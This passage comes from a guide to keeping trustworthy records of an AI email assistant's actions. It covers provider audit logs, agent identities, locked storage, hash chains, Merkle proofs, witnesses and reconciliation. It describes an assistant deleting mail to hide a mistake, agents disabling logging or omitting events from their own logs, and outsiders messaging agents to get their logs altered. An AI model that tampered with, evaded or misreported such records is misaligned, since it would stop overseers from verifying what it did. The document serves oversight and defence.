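An ordinary user's rights cover the mailbox but not the audit log, which is kept outside it. Searching the log requires the Audit Logs or View-Only Audit Logs role at Microsoft, or the Audit & Investigation privilege at Google. None of the Gmail scopes described earlier includes that privilege. At Microsoft, deleting a saved audit search removes only the search and its results, not the log entries.

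### What Microsoft 365 and Gmail record

Microsoft audits mailboxes by default in every organisation. It has a standard list of actions to log for each of three types of sign-in (owner, delegate and admin). The table compares Microsoft's list with the events in Google's *Schema for Gmail logs in BigQuery*, a guide to the fields in exported Gmail logs.

| What the assistant does | Microsoft's name for it | Does Microsoft log it by default? | Gmail event |
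|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a message | Send, SendAs or SendOnBehalf | Yes, though each name covers only some sign-in types | Message sent |
| Saves a draft | Create | For delegates and admins, but not owners | Message saved as draft |
| Reads a message | MailItemsAccessed | Yes | Message viewed, or application accessed a message |
| Archives a message | Move | No | Message archived |
| Moves a message to Deleted Items or Trash | MoveToDeletedItems | Yes | Message moved to Trash |
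| Deletes a message permanently, or removes it from Deleted Items or Trash | SoftDelete | Yes | Message permanently deleted |
| Purges a message from Recoverable Items | HardDelete | Yes | None listed |
| Changes an inbox rule or filter | UpdateInboxRules | Yes | None listed |

Microsoft's audit log records a message deleted with Shift+Delete as SoftDelete, because the message is still in Recoverable Items. An administrator who searches only for HardDelete will therefore miss most of what users think of as permanent deletion.

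Microsoft 365 doesn't log moves between folders by default, and Outlook archives a message by moving it. This is a serious gap for a firm that lets its assistant archive mail but not delete it, because the log won't show when a payment reminder left the inbox. An administrator can add the Move action to the list of logged actions for any sign-in type. Microsoft then stops managing that list, so someone has to add any actions Microsoft introduces later. The extra work is probably worthwhile for a mailbox that an assistant sorts.

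Gmail's audit log records archiving but has other gaps. It has events for classification labels, which organisations use to mark sensitive mail, but not for the ordinary labels an assistant uses for sorting. If the assistant files an invoice under the wrong label, the log may not show it. The log also has no event for creating a filter, which is another reason to withhold the settings scope.

### One deletion as it appears in the log

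Suppose the firm uses Microsoft 365, and on 1 March the assistant permanently deletes its email about invoice 212 from the owner's Sent Items folder. The table shows how the log entry might look depending on whether the assistant was working in the owner's signed-in session or using its own account with delegated access to the mailbox. The values are examples, but the fields come from a script in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Analyzing Exchange Message Delete Events in the Office 365 Audit Log* (2019) and a sample record from Microsoft.

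| Field | In the owner's session | From the assistant's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 March, 08:42 UTC | Same |
| User | owner@firm.example | assistant@firm.example |
| Sign-in type | Owner | Delegate |
| Mailbox | owner@firm.example | Same |
| Action | SoftDelete | Same |
| Result | Succeeded | Same |
| Subject | Re: Invoice 212 | Same |
| Folder | Sent Items | Same |
| Message ID | The email's unique identifier | Same |
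| Client | Outlook on the web | Same |
| IP address | The address that made the request | Same, if the assistant runs on the same machine |

The owner can tell the assistant's work from a person's by the user and the sign-in type, which are the only details that differ. The message ID in the entry also appears in the header of the supplier's copy, so the owner can confirm that the entry is about that email and not another with the same subject.

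In Gmail, an assistant with the modify scope could only have moved the email to Trash. The log entry would show the event, the time, and the email's subject, message ID and owner. If the assistant uses a connected app, the entry can also show the app's name and OAuth client ID. Administrators may have to add the application column to their search results to see these last two details.

The administrator should search while the email is still in Trash, because Google's search may not cover it afterwards.

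### What an entry leaves out

The entry contains the subject line but not the text, so the owner can't tell from "Re: Invoice 212" whether the assistant promised to pay by Friday. To find out, the owner needs the recovered message or the supplier's copy. An Update entry shows that someone changed a message or one of its properties, but the owner may need a hold to recover the original wording.

An audit log entry also doesn't give the reason for an action. The service writes the same entry whether the assistant was tidying too eagerly or hiding a mistake. The owner has to look for the reason in the chat history or the agent log, which are less trustworthy, but the audit log gives the exact time to look up.

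Searches of Microsoft's log can return duplicates, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Downside of Losing the Exchange Mailbox Audit Search Cmdlets* (2025). An administrator who finds 200 deletion entries should remove the duplicates before concluding that the assistant deleted 200 messages.

A missing audit log entry is weak evidence that an action did not happen. Microsoft acknowledges that searches may not find mailbox events for some users even when auditing is on. Several administrators have complained on Microsoft's blog that the results are incomplete, though they did not measure how much was missing.

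### How long entries last

The delays and retention periods below come from Microsoft's guide to searching the log and its page on retention policies, and from Google's list of retention periods.

| Log | Usual delay before an entry appears | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 mailbox actions, standard licence | 60 to 90 minutes, not guaranteed | 180 days |
| Microsoft 365 mailbox actions, E5 licence | 60 to 90 minutes, not guaranteed | One year, or up to ten with an add-on |
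| Gmail log events | A couple of minutes | 6 months |
| Google's log of access by connected apps | A couple of hours | 6 months |
| Google Vault log events | A couple of minutes | Indefinitely |

Some Microsoft pages give 90 days instead of 180, for reasons that no longer apply to new entries. One is that Exchange used to store audit records in a hidden folder in each mailbox, where they lasted 90 days by default. ColbyBoone (2025), a Microsoft employee, announced in *Microsoft Exchange Online* that Exchange would stop writing new records there on 1 March 2025. Microsoft's page on mailbox auditing still describes the old folder, but new entries are only in the organisation-wide log. A full Recoverable Items folder should therefore no longer prevent Exchange from recording new actions.

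The second reason is that, until October 2023, the organisation-wide log kept records for only 90 days under standard licences. A firm investigating a recent deletion can therefore expect 180 days of records, unless one of its own policies sets a shorter period.

With a standard licence, Microsoft's entry for the 1 March deletion would expire around 28 August. Extending the retention period in August wouldn't help, because policy changes apply only to entries added afterwards. The administrator has to export the entry before it expires to keep it.

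How long Microsoft keeps an audit entry depends on the licence of the account that performed the action. If the owner has an E5 licence but the assistant's separate account has a cheaper one, Microsoft keeps the owner's entries for a year and the assistant's for only 180 days. The firm should either buy an E5 licence for the assistant's account or export its entries more often.

### Telling the assistant from the owner

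When an agent works in the owner's signed-in session, the service logs its actions as the owner's. Other fields in the log may help tell the two apart. A cloud browser connects from its vendor's network, so its IP address may differ from the office's. Google's log can show which network an address belongs to. Microsoft's sample record also includes a session identifier, which may help group actions from one sign-in.

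These clues are weak. An agent working in the owner's desktop browser shows the same address and browser as the owner. Microsoft's *Detailed activity properties in the audit log* says that for some services, the recorded address may belong to a trusted application acting for the user, not the user's own device. An unfamiliar address could therefore belong to the assistant, an ordinary web service or an intruder.

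Delegated access gives a clearer record. Microsoft logs a delegate's actions under the delegate's own account, and Gmail's log has a field for the delegate's email address. But searching Microsoft's log for the owner's name misses what a delegate did in the owner's mailbox, so an owner who sees only those results might wrongly conclude that nobody had deleted anything. Office 365 for IT Pros recommends searching for the identifier of the owner's account instead, which finds entries that mention the mailbox, regardless of who performed the action.

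Microsoft's "admin" sign-in type doesn't prove that a human administrator opened the mailbox. It covers both searches with Microsoft's legal-search tools and access by applications that have permission to impersonate users.

In September 2025, Google announced a new log event for when its Gemini assistant accesses a Gmail message on a user's behalf. The entry names the application as Gemini or Gemini for Workspace, so an administrator can distinguish that access from the user's own reading. The application name and client ID also distinguish other companies' assistants from the user, provided the assistant connects as an app and not through the user's browser.

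Google's separate log of connected apps records when a user authorises an app. An administrator can use it to see when the assistant first got access, and whether the owner has connected another assistant and forgotten about it.

Gmail's log also has a true-or-false field called "By an agent", and others for the agent's name, identifier and product. Google lists Workspace Studio, its tool for automated workflows, as an example of a product. But Gmail doesn't support these agent details for message delivery events, so their absence from a delivery entry doesn't show that a person sent the message. The "By an agent" field also may not identify every outside assistant.

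Because these labels vary so much, the firm should test its own setup. The owner can ask the assistant to move a harmless message to Trash, and the administrator can check which user, sign-in type and application appear in the log. If the entry looks the same as one for a deletion by the owner, the firm won't be able to tell from the log which of them deleted a message.

### Separate identities for agents

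Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in a report on managing the risks of agents, published alongside an international agreement on AI safety research priorities. They recommend "traceable identity", which means being able to establish which agent acted, for whom and with what authorisation. They also cite the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for sign-in systems, which argues that an agent should present credentials showing both its own identity and the permission the user has given it, instead of acting as if it were the user. A log entry could then name both the agent and the user.

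Google and Microsoft already offer parts of this. Google Cloud gives each agent on its Agent Engine platform a separate identity, tied to the environment where the agent runs, so that someone who steals the credentials can't use them elsewhere. Microsoft offers identities for agents through Entra Agent ID. It also has a separate audit format for its own assistant, Copilot, and says this covers how and when people used Copilot and which stored files it accessed. These services don't automatically cover an assistant that a small firm buys elsewhere and connects to its mailbox.

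Shared standards are less mature. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a draft on agent identity called AIMS. Drafts can change or lapse, so a firm can't yet expect its mail provider to follow this one.

Some systems also create many agents, each for a single task, and delete them soon afterwards. Giving each one a permanent account would be impractical, and Bengio and colleagues describe temporary credentials as the alternative. An investigator would then also need a record of which task each credential was for, because the agent would no longer exist.

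For now, a small firm can get most of the benefit by giving its assistant a separate account with delegated access. Nobody else should know the account's password, because if a colleague signs in as the assistant to fix a problem, the log won't show which of them acted. The firm should also avoid renaming the account during an investigation, since Google says searches of its Gmail log don't return results under a user's old name.

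Even if the assistant has a separate identity, the log shows only which account acted. If the owner tells the assistant to delete the email and later denies giving the instruction, the log will correctly attribute the deletion to the assistant but won't show who asked for it. To find the instruction, an investigator would need the chat history, ideally in a copy the owner can't edit.

### Keeping the agent away from logging controls

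A separate account is of limited use if the assistant can turn off the log. Security standards have long addressed the same risk with human staff. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) points to two controls in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AC-5 covers separation of duties, the principle that one person should not control a whole sensitive process. AU-9 covers protecting audit information, including from unauthorised changes and deletion.

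For the small firm, these controls mean that the assistant should not have any role that governs logging. The person who runs the assistant shouldn't have one either, if the firm is large enough to give it to someone else. That person can instruct the assistant and may be embarrassed by the results, so an outside auditor would have less reason to trust a log they control.

Administrators can't delete entries from Google's log, but Microsoft lets those with the right roles turn off auditing, exempt a user from it or shorten the retention period for future entries. Turning off mailbox auditing doesn't erase existing entries, which remain until they expire as normal, so the main danger is a period with no new entries.

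Someone other than the person who runs the assistant should check Microsoft's settings before the assistant starts work and every few months afterwards. They should confirm that auditing is on for the whole organisation and that no exemption covers the owner's account or the assistant's. They shouldn't rely on the property that appears to show whether auditing is on for a single mailbox. Microsoft warns that this property always reads "True" when displayed in the usual way, whatever the real setting.

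An owner who has to be the administrator can do everyday work from an ordinary account and keep a separate administrator account, never signing in to it on the assistant's machine. This keeps the assistant away from the logging controls, but the owner still has access to them. If the firm needs records that a customer or regulator will believe, it could have its outside IT provider hold the administrator role. A partner or accountant who only needs to read Microsoft's log can have the View-Only Audit Logs role.

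The firm should also send copies of the log to an account under someone else's control. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Mailbox auditing*, part of the Australian government's security guidance, recommends exporting the mailbox audit log to a central logging service. Microsoft provides an interface that lets other software collect entries automatically and keep them for longer than 180 days.

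Google customers need to check which logs their copies include. Google can share Workspace logs with Google Cloud, including records of administrator changes, sign-ins and connected apps, but Gmail is not on its list of shared logs. Firms can export Gmail logs separately to BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, and keep them there for as long as they need. A firm gains little from either copy if the same administrator also controls the original.

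Automatic copying is best because it exports each entry soon after the service writes it. A small firm without the software for this could have its accountant or IT provider export the log every week, and immediately after an incident. The exports contain names, subject lines and IP addresses, so the firm should limit who can read them. It also needs to protect them from changes, for example with storage that prevents overwriting.

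### Logs kept by the agent's own software

The audit log can't replace the agent log, which may contain the user's request, the details and results of each tool call, and sometimes the model's reasoning. The agent log may also be the only record of work that never reached the service, such as an invoice the assistant read and decided not to file. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from OpenAI to give users a ledger of an agent's actions, so that they can review its work afterwards without approving every step. An owner would find such a ledger much easier to read than a provider's audit log.

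These logs are hard to protect. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents of the OpenClaw type keep a simple log file without the protections that operating systems give their own logs. In their tests, an outsider who could message the agent could get its log altered in three of four agents. The attack failed only on Nanobot, a deliberately small program. It succeeded on IronClaw, whose developers had made security a priority, so an owner can't assume that a product sold as secure has a trustworthy log. They recommend that only the software running the agent should be able to write to the log.

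Logs can also lose entries without any tampering. When two programs wrote to the same log at once in Jing's system, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning. With eight programs, 31.32% did. Those figures are from one system, and other software may handle simultaneous writes better, but a firm with several assistants should ask the vendor whether the assistants share a log file. If they do, the safest choice is to give each assistant its own.

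Cua's *Computer History Agent Integration* describes a design that gives the agent less control over its history. Cua makes software that agents use to operate a computer. Its history feature, which the user has to turn on, keeps an encrypted record of the actions agents perform through that software. With permission, an agent can read parts of this history, for example to resume an interrupted task. It can't control what the software records, and it has no access to the encrypted files or the key. The software also records each time an agent reads part of the history.

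The design separates the right to read the history from the right to change it, whereas many products combine the two. An assistant often has good reason to read what it did yesterday but rarely needs to change that record. Each event in the history also has a number, so a missing number reveals a gap, and the software reports how many events it failed to record.

Cua's history, which is an early preview, could show that the assistant performed an action in the mail program at 08:42, but not which message it deleted. To protect privacy, it leaves out screenshots, typed text, web addresses, window titles and the details of tool calls. It keeps events for seven days by default, so an owner who reviews the assistant's work every two weeks would find only the second week's events. It also covers only actions that go through Cua's software.

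Cua's history is not an independent record by the definition used here, because the software that carries out the agent's actions also writes the history. It is still better than a file the agent can edit. If the history shows an action at the same moment as a deletion in the provider's audit log, the owner has good reason to think the agent was responsible, even if the provider logged the deletion under the owner's name.

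### The EU's logging requirement

The law will require some firms to use AI systems that keep logs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. An assistant that filters job applications may well count as high-risk, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, but one that sorts invoices is unlikely to.

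The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Bengio and colleagues see regulators in several countries moving towards logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct what an agent did. The wording they quote from Article 12 requires automatic recording but does not require anyone other than the system's operator to control the record. A firm could therefore meet this requirement and still be unable to convince a customer that nobody had altered its log.

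## Making stored logs append-only

An exported audit log is an ordinary file, and anyone who can write to its folder can edit or delete it. The firm can keep the log in a storage service that prevents files from being changed or deleted before a set date. It can also add fingerprints to the log, which let a reader detect changes but don't prevent them.

Locked storage protects the log from people and programs that get into the storage account, such as an intruder, an agent with more rights than it needs, or an administrator who deletes the wrong folder. Fingerprints help a reader who doesn't trust whoever keeps the log. If the firm sends the supplier a log of the assistant's work, the supplier can't tell from the file alone whether someone edited it after it left locked storage. A firm that may have to convince outsiders needs both methods, though neither can restore an event that nobody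 recorded.

### Storage that refuses changes

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all offer "write once, read many" storage, which prevents a file from being overwritten or deleted until its retention period ends.

The retention period normally starts when the file enters storage. Under a one-year rule, a log uploaded on 8 March stays locked until 8 March the following year. A new rule may also cover files already in storage, but the time they have spent there counts toward the period. In an example from Google Cloud, a new one-year rule protects a month-old file for another 11 months but does not protect a two-year-old file. The firm should therefore set the rule before it starts collecting logs.

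Each provider has a weaker setting that some administrators can override and a stronger one that nobody can. The table draws on AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* and on the storage guides from Microsoft and Google Cloud.

| Service | Setting an administrator can override | Setting nobody can override | What could still end the protection early |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS S3 | Governance mode, with a special permission | Compliance mode, which binds even the account's root user | Deleting the whole AWS account |
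| Azure Blob Storage | Unlocked policy | Locked policy | An unpaid bill, depending on the contract |
| Google Cloud Storage | Unlocked retention policy | Locked retention policy | Deleting the project, after an owner removes the block that Google places on doing so |

With the stronger setting, an administrator can lengthen the retention period but not shorten it. The exceptions in the last column are a reason to have the accountant or IT provider own the storage account, and to make sure someone pays its bill.

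The weaker setting is enough to stop an assistant that lacks the override permission from deleting locked files, but it offers less protection against an administrator's mistake. The AWS website sends the override instruction by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked file there without an extra step.

If the firm accidentally chooses ten years under the stronger setting, it can't remove personal details from its audit exports before the ten years are up. AWS suggests testing a retention period in governance mode first. Microsoft recommends locking an Azure policy soon after testing it, typically within 24 hours. A small firm could lock its logs for a year and extend the period for any file that becomes part of a dispute. All three providers also offer holds with no end date, but anyone with the right permission can lift one, so a hold can't replace a locked period.

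The program that uploads the logs should have permission only to add files. On AWS, a retention period set on an individual file overrides the default for the whole store, so the administrator should also enforce a minimum retention period for uploads.

AWS locks each version of a file separately. If someone uploads another file with the same name, AWS keeps both and shows the newer one first. An ordinary delete request adds a marker that hides the file, so it looks deleted, but the locked version remains. An investigator who can't find a log should list all the versions before concluding that it is gone.

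These services lock whole files, so software that adds lines to an existing log will fail once the file is locked. Azure has an option, explained in Microsoft's setup instructions, that lets programs add data to the end of certain files without changing what is already there. Otherwise, the firm can upload a new file every hour or every day. The interval should be short because entries are unprotected until they are uploaded.

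### A hash chain of four entries

A hash function turns text of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one letter of the text gives a very different hash, and the function is designed so that nobody can feasibly find another text with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it. If *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint of entry *i* is

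*hᵢ* = *H*(text of entry *i*, *hᵢ₋₁*).

Here are four entries about the assistant's reply to the supplier. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | What the log records | Previous fingerprint, stored in this entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 February, 09:10: read the supplier's email about invoice 212 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 27 February, 09:12: sent a reply promising payment by Friday | 7c1e | b94a |
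| 3 | 27 February, 09:13: filed invoice 212 | b94a | 2f60 |
| 4 | 1 March, 08:42: deleted the reply | 2f60 | e8d3 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "sent a reply acknowledging the invoice". A reader who recalculates the fingerprints gets 7c1e for entry 1, which matches the value stored in entry 2. The altered entry 2 now gives 51c7, but entry 3 still stores b94a, so this check fails. The next check passes because entry 3 hasn't changed. The reader knows roughly where the alteration is, but not the original text. Removing entry 2, or swapping it with entry 3, also breaks the chain.

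The check can't detect a change to entry 4, the last one, because no later entry stores its fingerprint. Someone could also delete entry 4, and the remaining three would still pass.

A bigger weakness is that anyone can calculate a hash. Whoever altered entry 2 could put 51c7 into entry 3, recalculate that entry's fingerprint, and put the result into entry 4. The rebuilt chain would pass every check. Signing each entry doesn't help if the firm itself rebuilds the chain, since it holds the signing key.

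### Checkpoints held by someone else

The rebuilt chain differs from the original in its last fingerprint, which is no longer e8d3. Someone outside the firm's control who kept that value can expose the change.

The firm's IT provider could, for example, send the accountant a checkpoint every Friday, giving the number of entries and the last fingerprint. A full SHA-256 fingerprint is 64 characters long and doesn't let the accountant read the log. Months later, a reader can recalculate the chain up to the same entry and compare the result with the accountant's copy. If they differ, someone has changed the log since that Friday.

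Zhao gives a constructed example in which nobody outside the company holds a checkpoint of an agent's log. The log is signed and chained, and it passes verification, but it lacks an email that appears in a mail gateway's records. An auditor can't rule out that the company rewrote the chain and signed it again.

A checkpoint covers only the entries that existed when the firm sent it. With weekly checkpoints, someone could rewrite up to a week of recent entries without contradicting the last one, so the firm should send an extra checkpoint as soon as it discovers an incident. The accountant can't recover the original text from a fingerprint, so the firm also needs the copy in locked storage.

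A commercial timestamping authority can take the accountant's place by signing a fingerprint together with the time it arrived. *NovaFabric* (2026) uses this for AI agents by packaging the record of a whole agent session, signing it, and adding a trusted timestamp.

AWS offers a similar arrangement for CloudTrail, its log of activity in a customer's account. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, customers who turn the feature on receive a digest file every hour. Each digest lists a hash of each log file from that hour and includes the previous digest's signature, so the digests form a chain. AWS signs them with a private key, so the customer can't rebuild the chain and re-sign it.

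A command validates the logs by working backwards from the newest digest, checking each digest's signature and then the log files it lists. If a digest is missing or invalid, the command reports which period it can't validate. In an example from AWS, one of 23 digests fails, while all 63 log files that the command could check are valid. Someone who read only the log file result would miss that part of the period is unverified.

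Turning the feature on doesn't run these checks, so the firm needs to schedule them. The digests are stored in the same place as the logs, though in a separate folder. An administrator could delete both, and validation would report the loss but couldn't restore the files. CloudTrail suits a firm whose assistant works in AWS, but it doesn't validate Gmail or Microsoft 365 logs that the firm only stores there.

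### Keys that change over time

An intruder who takes over the computer that writes a log may find the log's secret key there, and could use it to give altered entries valid marks. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) describes a way to protect the entries written before the break-in. This protection is often called forward integrity.

The computer marks each entry with a tag that only someone with the secret key can calculate. It then replaces the key with a new one that it derives from the old one, and erases the old one. In a simple version that changes the key after every entry, the rule is

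*Kᵢ₊₁* = *H*(*Kᵢ*).

The log computer starts with *K₁*, and the accountant keeps a copy. The computer tags entry 1 with *K₁*, hashes *K₁* to get *K₂*, and then erases *K₁*. It repeats this for entries 2 and 3, using the newest key each time. An intruder who breaks in just before entry 4 finds only *K₄*. The intruder can calculate *K₅* and every later key, but can't reverse the hash to get *K₂*, and so can't make a valid tag for an altered entry 2. The accountant can calculate every key from *K₁* and check all the tags.

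The intruder can still write false entries from that point on, with tags that look valid. They may also be able to delete entries from the end of the log without invalidating the tags on the others, so the accountant needs to know how many entries to expect.

Forward integrity also depends on the log computer having been run honestly before the break-in. If the people running it kept *K₁* instead of erasing it, they could rewrite the whole log. Forward integrity is a good defence against an agent or intruder that gains control of the computer partway through, but it won't reassure a supplier who distrusts the firm itself, for whom outside checkpoints are better.

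### Merkle trees and their two proofs

To check one entry in a hash chain against the latest checkpoint, a reader also needs every later entry. This is slow for a long log, and the firm may not want to show the supplier its other correspondence. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining fingerprints in pairs.

The software hashes the text of each of the four entries above to get the fingerprints *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes *a* and *b* together to get *ab*, and *c* and *d* together to get *cd*. Finally, it hashes *ab* and *cd* together to get the root, a single fingerprint for the whole log. The firm gives the root to the accountant as its checkpoint.

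An inclusion proof shows that one entry belongs to the log. To prove that entry 2 does, the firm gives the supplier the entry and two fingerprints, *a* and *cd*. The supplier:

1. calculates *b* from the entry;
2. hashes *a* and *b* to get *ab*;
3. hashes *ab* and *cd*, and compares the result with the root that the accountant holds.

The supplier never sees the other three entries. If the firm had altered entry 2 after sending the checkpoint, the last step would give a different root.

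A tree of four entries needs two fingerprints for this proof, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of one million entries needs about 20. Each fingerprint is 32 bytes, so the proof takes up about 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log is the older one with entries added at the end. Suppose the log grows from four entries to six. The accountant has the old root, and the firm supplies *ef*, the combined fingerprint of the two new entries. The accountant hashes the old root with *ef* and should get the new root. If the firm had changed any of the first four entries, it would have to find a value to replace *ef* that still produced the new root, which isn't feasible. When the old log doesn't fill a complete half of the new tree, the proof needs a few more fingerprints.

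Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, already uses these proofs on a very large scale. *Right to History* (2026) notes that the system protects billions of certificates, and cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

### Showing different logs to different readers

A firm could show the supplier and the auditor different versions of its log. Entry 2 records a promise of payment in the supplier's version but not in the auditor's. Each version has its own root, passes every internal check, and grows with valid consistency proofs, so the supplier and the auditor would discover the difference only by comparing roots for the same number of entries.

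Most readers won't think to compare, so some systems use outside witnesses. Each time the log grows, a witness checks the consistency proof against the last root it signed, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Readers accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. To maintain two versions of the log, the firm would have to persuade the witnesses to sign both. The accountant could be a witness for a small firm, but adding a second witness that doesn't depend on the firm's fees would be more convincing.

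*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a way to apply this to AI agents. The service that an agent calls signs a receipt for the action, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a Merkle log that witnesses also sign. A mail provider using this design would give the owner a receipt that the agent had no part in writing. The design doesn't protect against a service that colludes in a false record or against someone suppressing a receipt. Services also have no strong reason to adopt it yet.

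*HANSARD* (2026) uses "witness" differently, to mean separate recorders at the points an agent has to pass through, such as tool calls and messages to other agents. Each recorder numbers its entries, as Cua's history does, and regularly publishes its roots to an append-only log.

### What the agent recorders cost and caught

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined several of these methods and tested what each one added. For every action, their recorder logs eight things:

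- the action the model proposed;
- the automatic checks that the software ran on it;
- any human approval;
- the command that actually ran;
- its effects;
- the documents and tool results the agent had used;
- the versions of the agent and its tools;
- which other agent, if any, had asked for the action.

It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because of privacy and because some vendors may forbid customers to log it.

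The recorder links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events. It then hashes each tree's root *Mₜ* with the previous batch's result *Rₜ₋₁* to get *Rₜ* = *H*(*Mₜ*, *Rₜ₋₁*), so a missing batch breaks the sequence. It publishes *Rₜ* on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. It can also encrypt the contents of each event separately, so a firm can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

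The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often the recorder's checks caught each kind of tampering.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
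| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain's 90% means that it caught changes at nine positions out of ten, missing only those to the final event, as the four-entry chain above would. There were no false alarms. The results are strong, but they are mostly what would be expected from the mathematics, and they depend on the tamperer not having replaced the stored fingerprints too. Someone who controls the whole computer could delete the most recent events from the end of the log, and detecting that requires a copy or checkpoint kept elsewhere.

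For each event, the full recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Roughly one event in 100 took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close a batch and sign its root. The recorder would not noticeably slow an assistant that waits a second or more for a language model. Most of the events were synthetic, but the pattern was the same for 38 real ones from a coding agent.

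*AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core. That was 93 times as slow as adding items to a list in memory, but still far faster than an agent acts. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), which is about small connected devices and not agents, reports more than 130,000 log entries a second with Merkle trees, using under 5 MB of memory.

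Calculating fingerprints therefore adds little overhead, and the harder problems come from ordinary file handling. The separation-of-duties system that Jing tested keeps its ledger where the agent can't write to it. The ledger records each decision on whether to allow an action, whether the action ran, and how it ended. When the system handled one action at a time, it recorded all of these. The losses already described happened only when several programs wrote at once, which also garbled 12 lines. The software skipped garbled lines without a warning, so only a separate check would have revealed them.

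Jing fixed the losses by making each program lock the file, write its entry in one go, and wait until the entry was on the disk. The system then lost no entries in five runs each with one, two, four and eight programs writing, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Entries in a hash chain must also be written one at a time, because each stores the fingerprint of the completed entry before it. Agent Flight Recorder therefore puts all events through a single writer.

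A ledger can also become slow to search. At 50,000 lines, Jing's system took 164 milliseconds to find a recent record because it read the whole file. Reading from the end cut that to under one millisecond, but finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines in a month or two. A small firm can avoid the problem by starting a new file each month and copying the old file's last fingerprint into the first line of the new one.

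### What a public ledger adds

In the Agent Flight Recorder tests, only the version with published roots caught a second copy of the log. It did this by comparing the suspect log with fingerprints recorded earlier, and fingerprints in the accountant's files would have exposed the same mismatch. The tests didn't compare a blockchain with a timestamping service or any other outside checkpoint, so they don't show that a blockchain detects more.

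They argue for a public ledger because an accountant, a timestamping service or a witnessed log requires both sides of a dispute to accept whoever holds the checkpoint. If two companies' agents deal with each other and something goes wrong, the companies may never have agreed on anyone. A public ledger gives them a record that neither controls, that anyone can read, and that survives if one company goes out of business.

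The two companies still have to agree beforehand which account on the ledger belongs to the firm. Otherwise, the firm could publish two logs under two accounts and later pick the more convenient one. The ledger holds only fingerprints, so if the firm loses the log or refuses to hand it over, the other company can prove that a log existed but can't read it. The firm could also delay publishing its roots, so someone has to watch for delays.

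Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing a root for every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices, so actual costs could be quite different.

Batches of 100 events suit a busy agent. At one event a second, only the last 100 seconds of the log can be rewritten. An office assistant that takes 200 actions a day would need half a day to fill a batch, so its owner should publish or send checkpoints at fixed times instead.

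Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain in write-once storage enough for a firm's internal audits, and say that a witnessed log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor. The small firm and its supplier already know each other, so the firm can send the same weekly checkpoint to its accountant and to the supplier. Either recipient can then show later that the log has changed, without having to trust a blockchain they have never used.

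## Checking the agent's work against independent records

Hash chains and outside checkpoints protect a log's integrity (nobody has altered the recorded entries) but not its completeness (the log includes every event). If the assistant's software never writes an entry for an email, the log still passes every check, because the chain links only the entries that were written.

Dai and colleagues tested this on aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its record and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the language model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check, because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

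The researchers had also kept a second log outside aider, which recorded the messages between aider and the model, the programs that aider started and the files it changed. They then compared the two records, treating entries found only in the outside log as omissions and entries found only in aider's record as fabrications. This comparison, called reconciliation, exposed all 28 faults.

A harder test used a model from a different company, and the researchers fixed the matching rules before the runs began. Reconciliation found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. It also found tool calls missing from 15 of the untouched records, but these were real omissions caused by the SWE-agent fault described earlier. The tasks were short coding jobs, so the detection rate may not carry over to office work.

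Having AI models read the records did not work nearly as well. Dai and colleagues asked two models whether aider's records were faithful. The first rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. The second rejected 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones, so neither model could tell the two kinds apart.

### Why the agent log is not enough

Zhao gives a general argument for why an auditor needs a second record. It extends *Auditable Agents* (2026), which deals with judging a single action, to claims about many actions, such as "a person approved every email the agent sent in March". The argument goes as follows:

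1. Imagine two versions of March. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it sends the same two and then a third without approval, which it leaves out of its log.
2. The agent log is identical in both versions.
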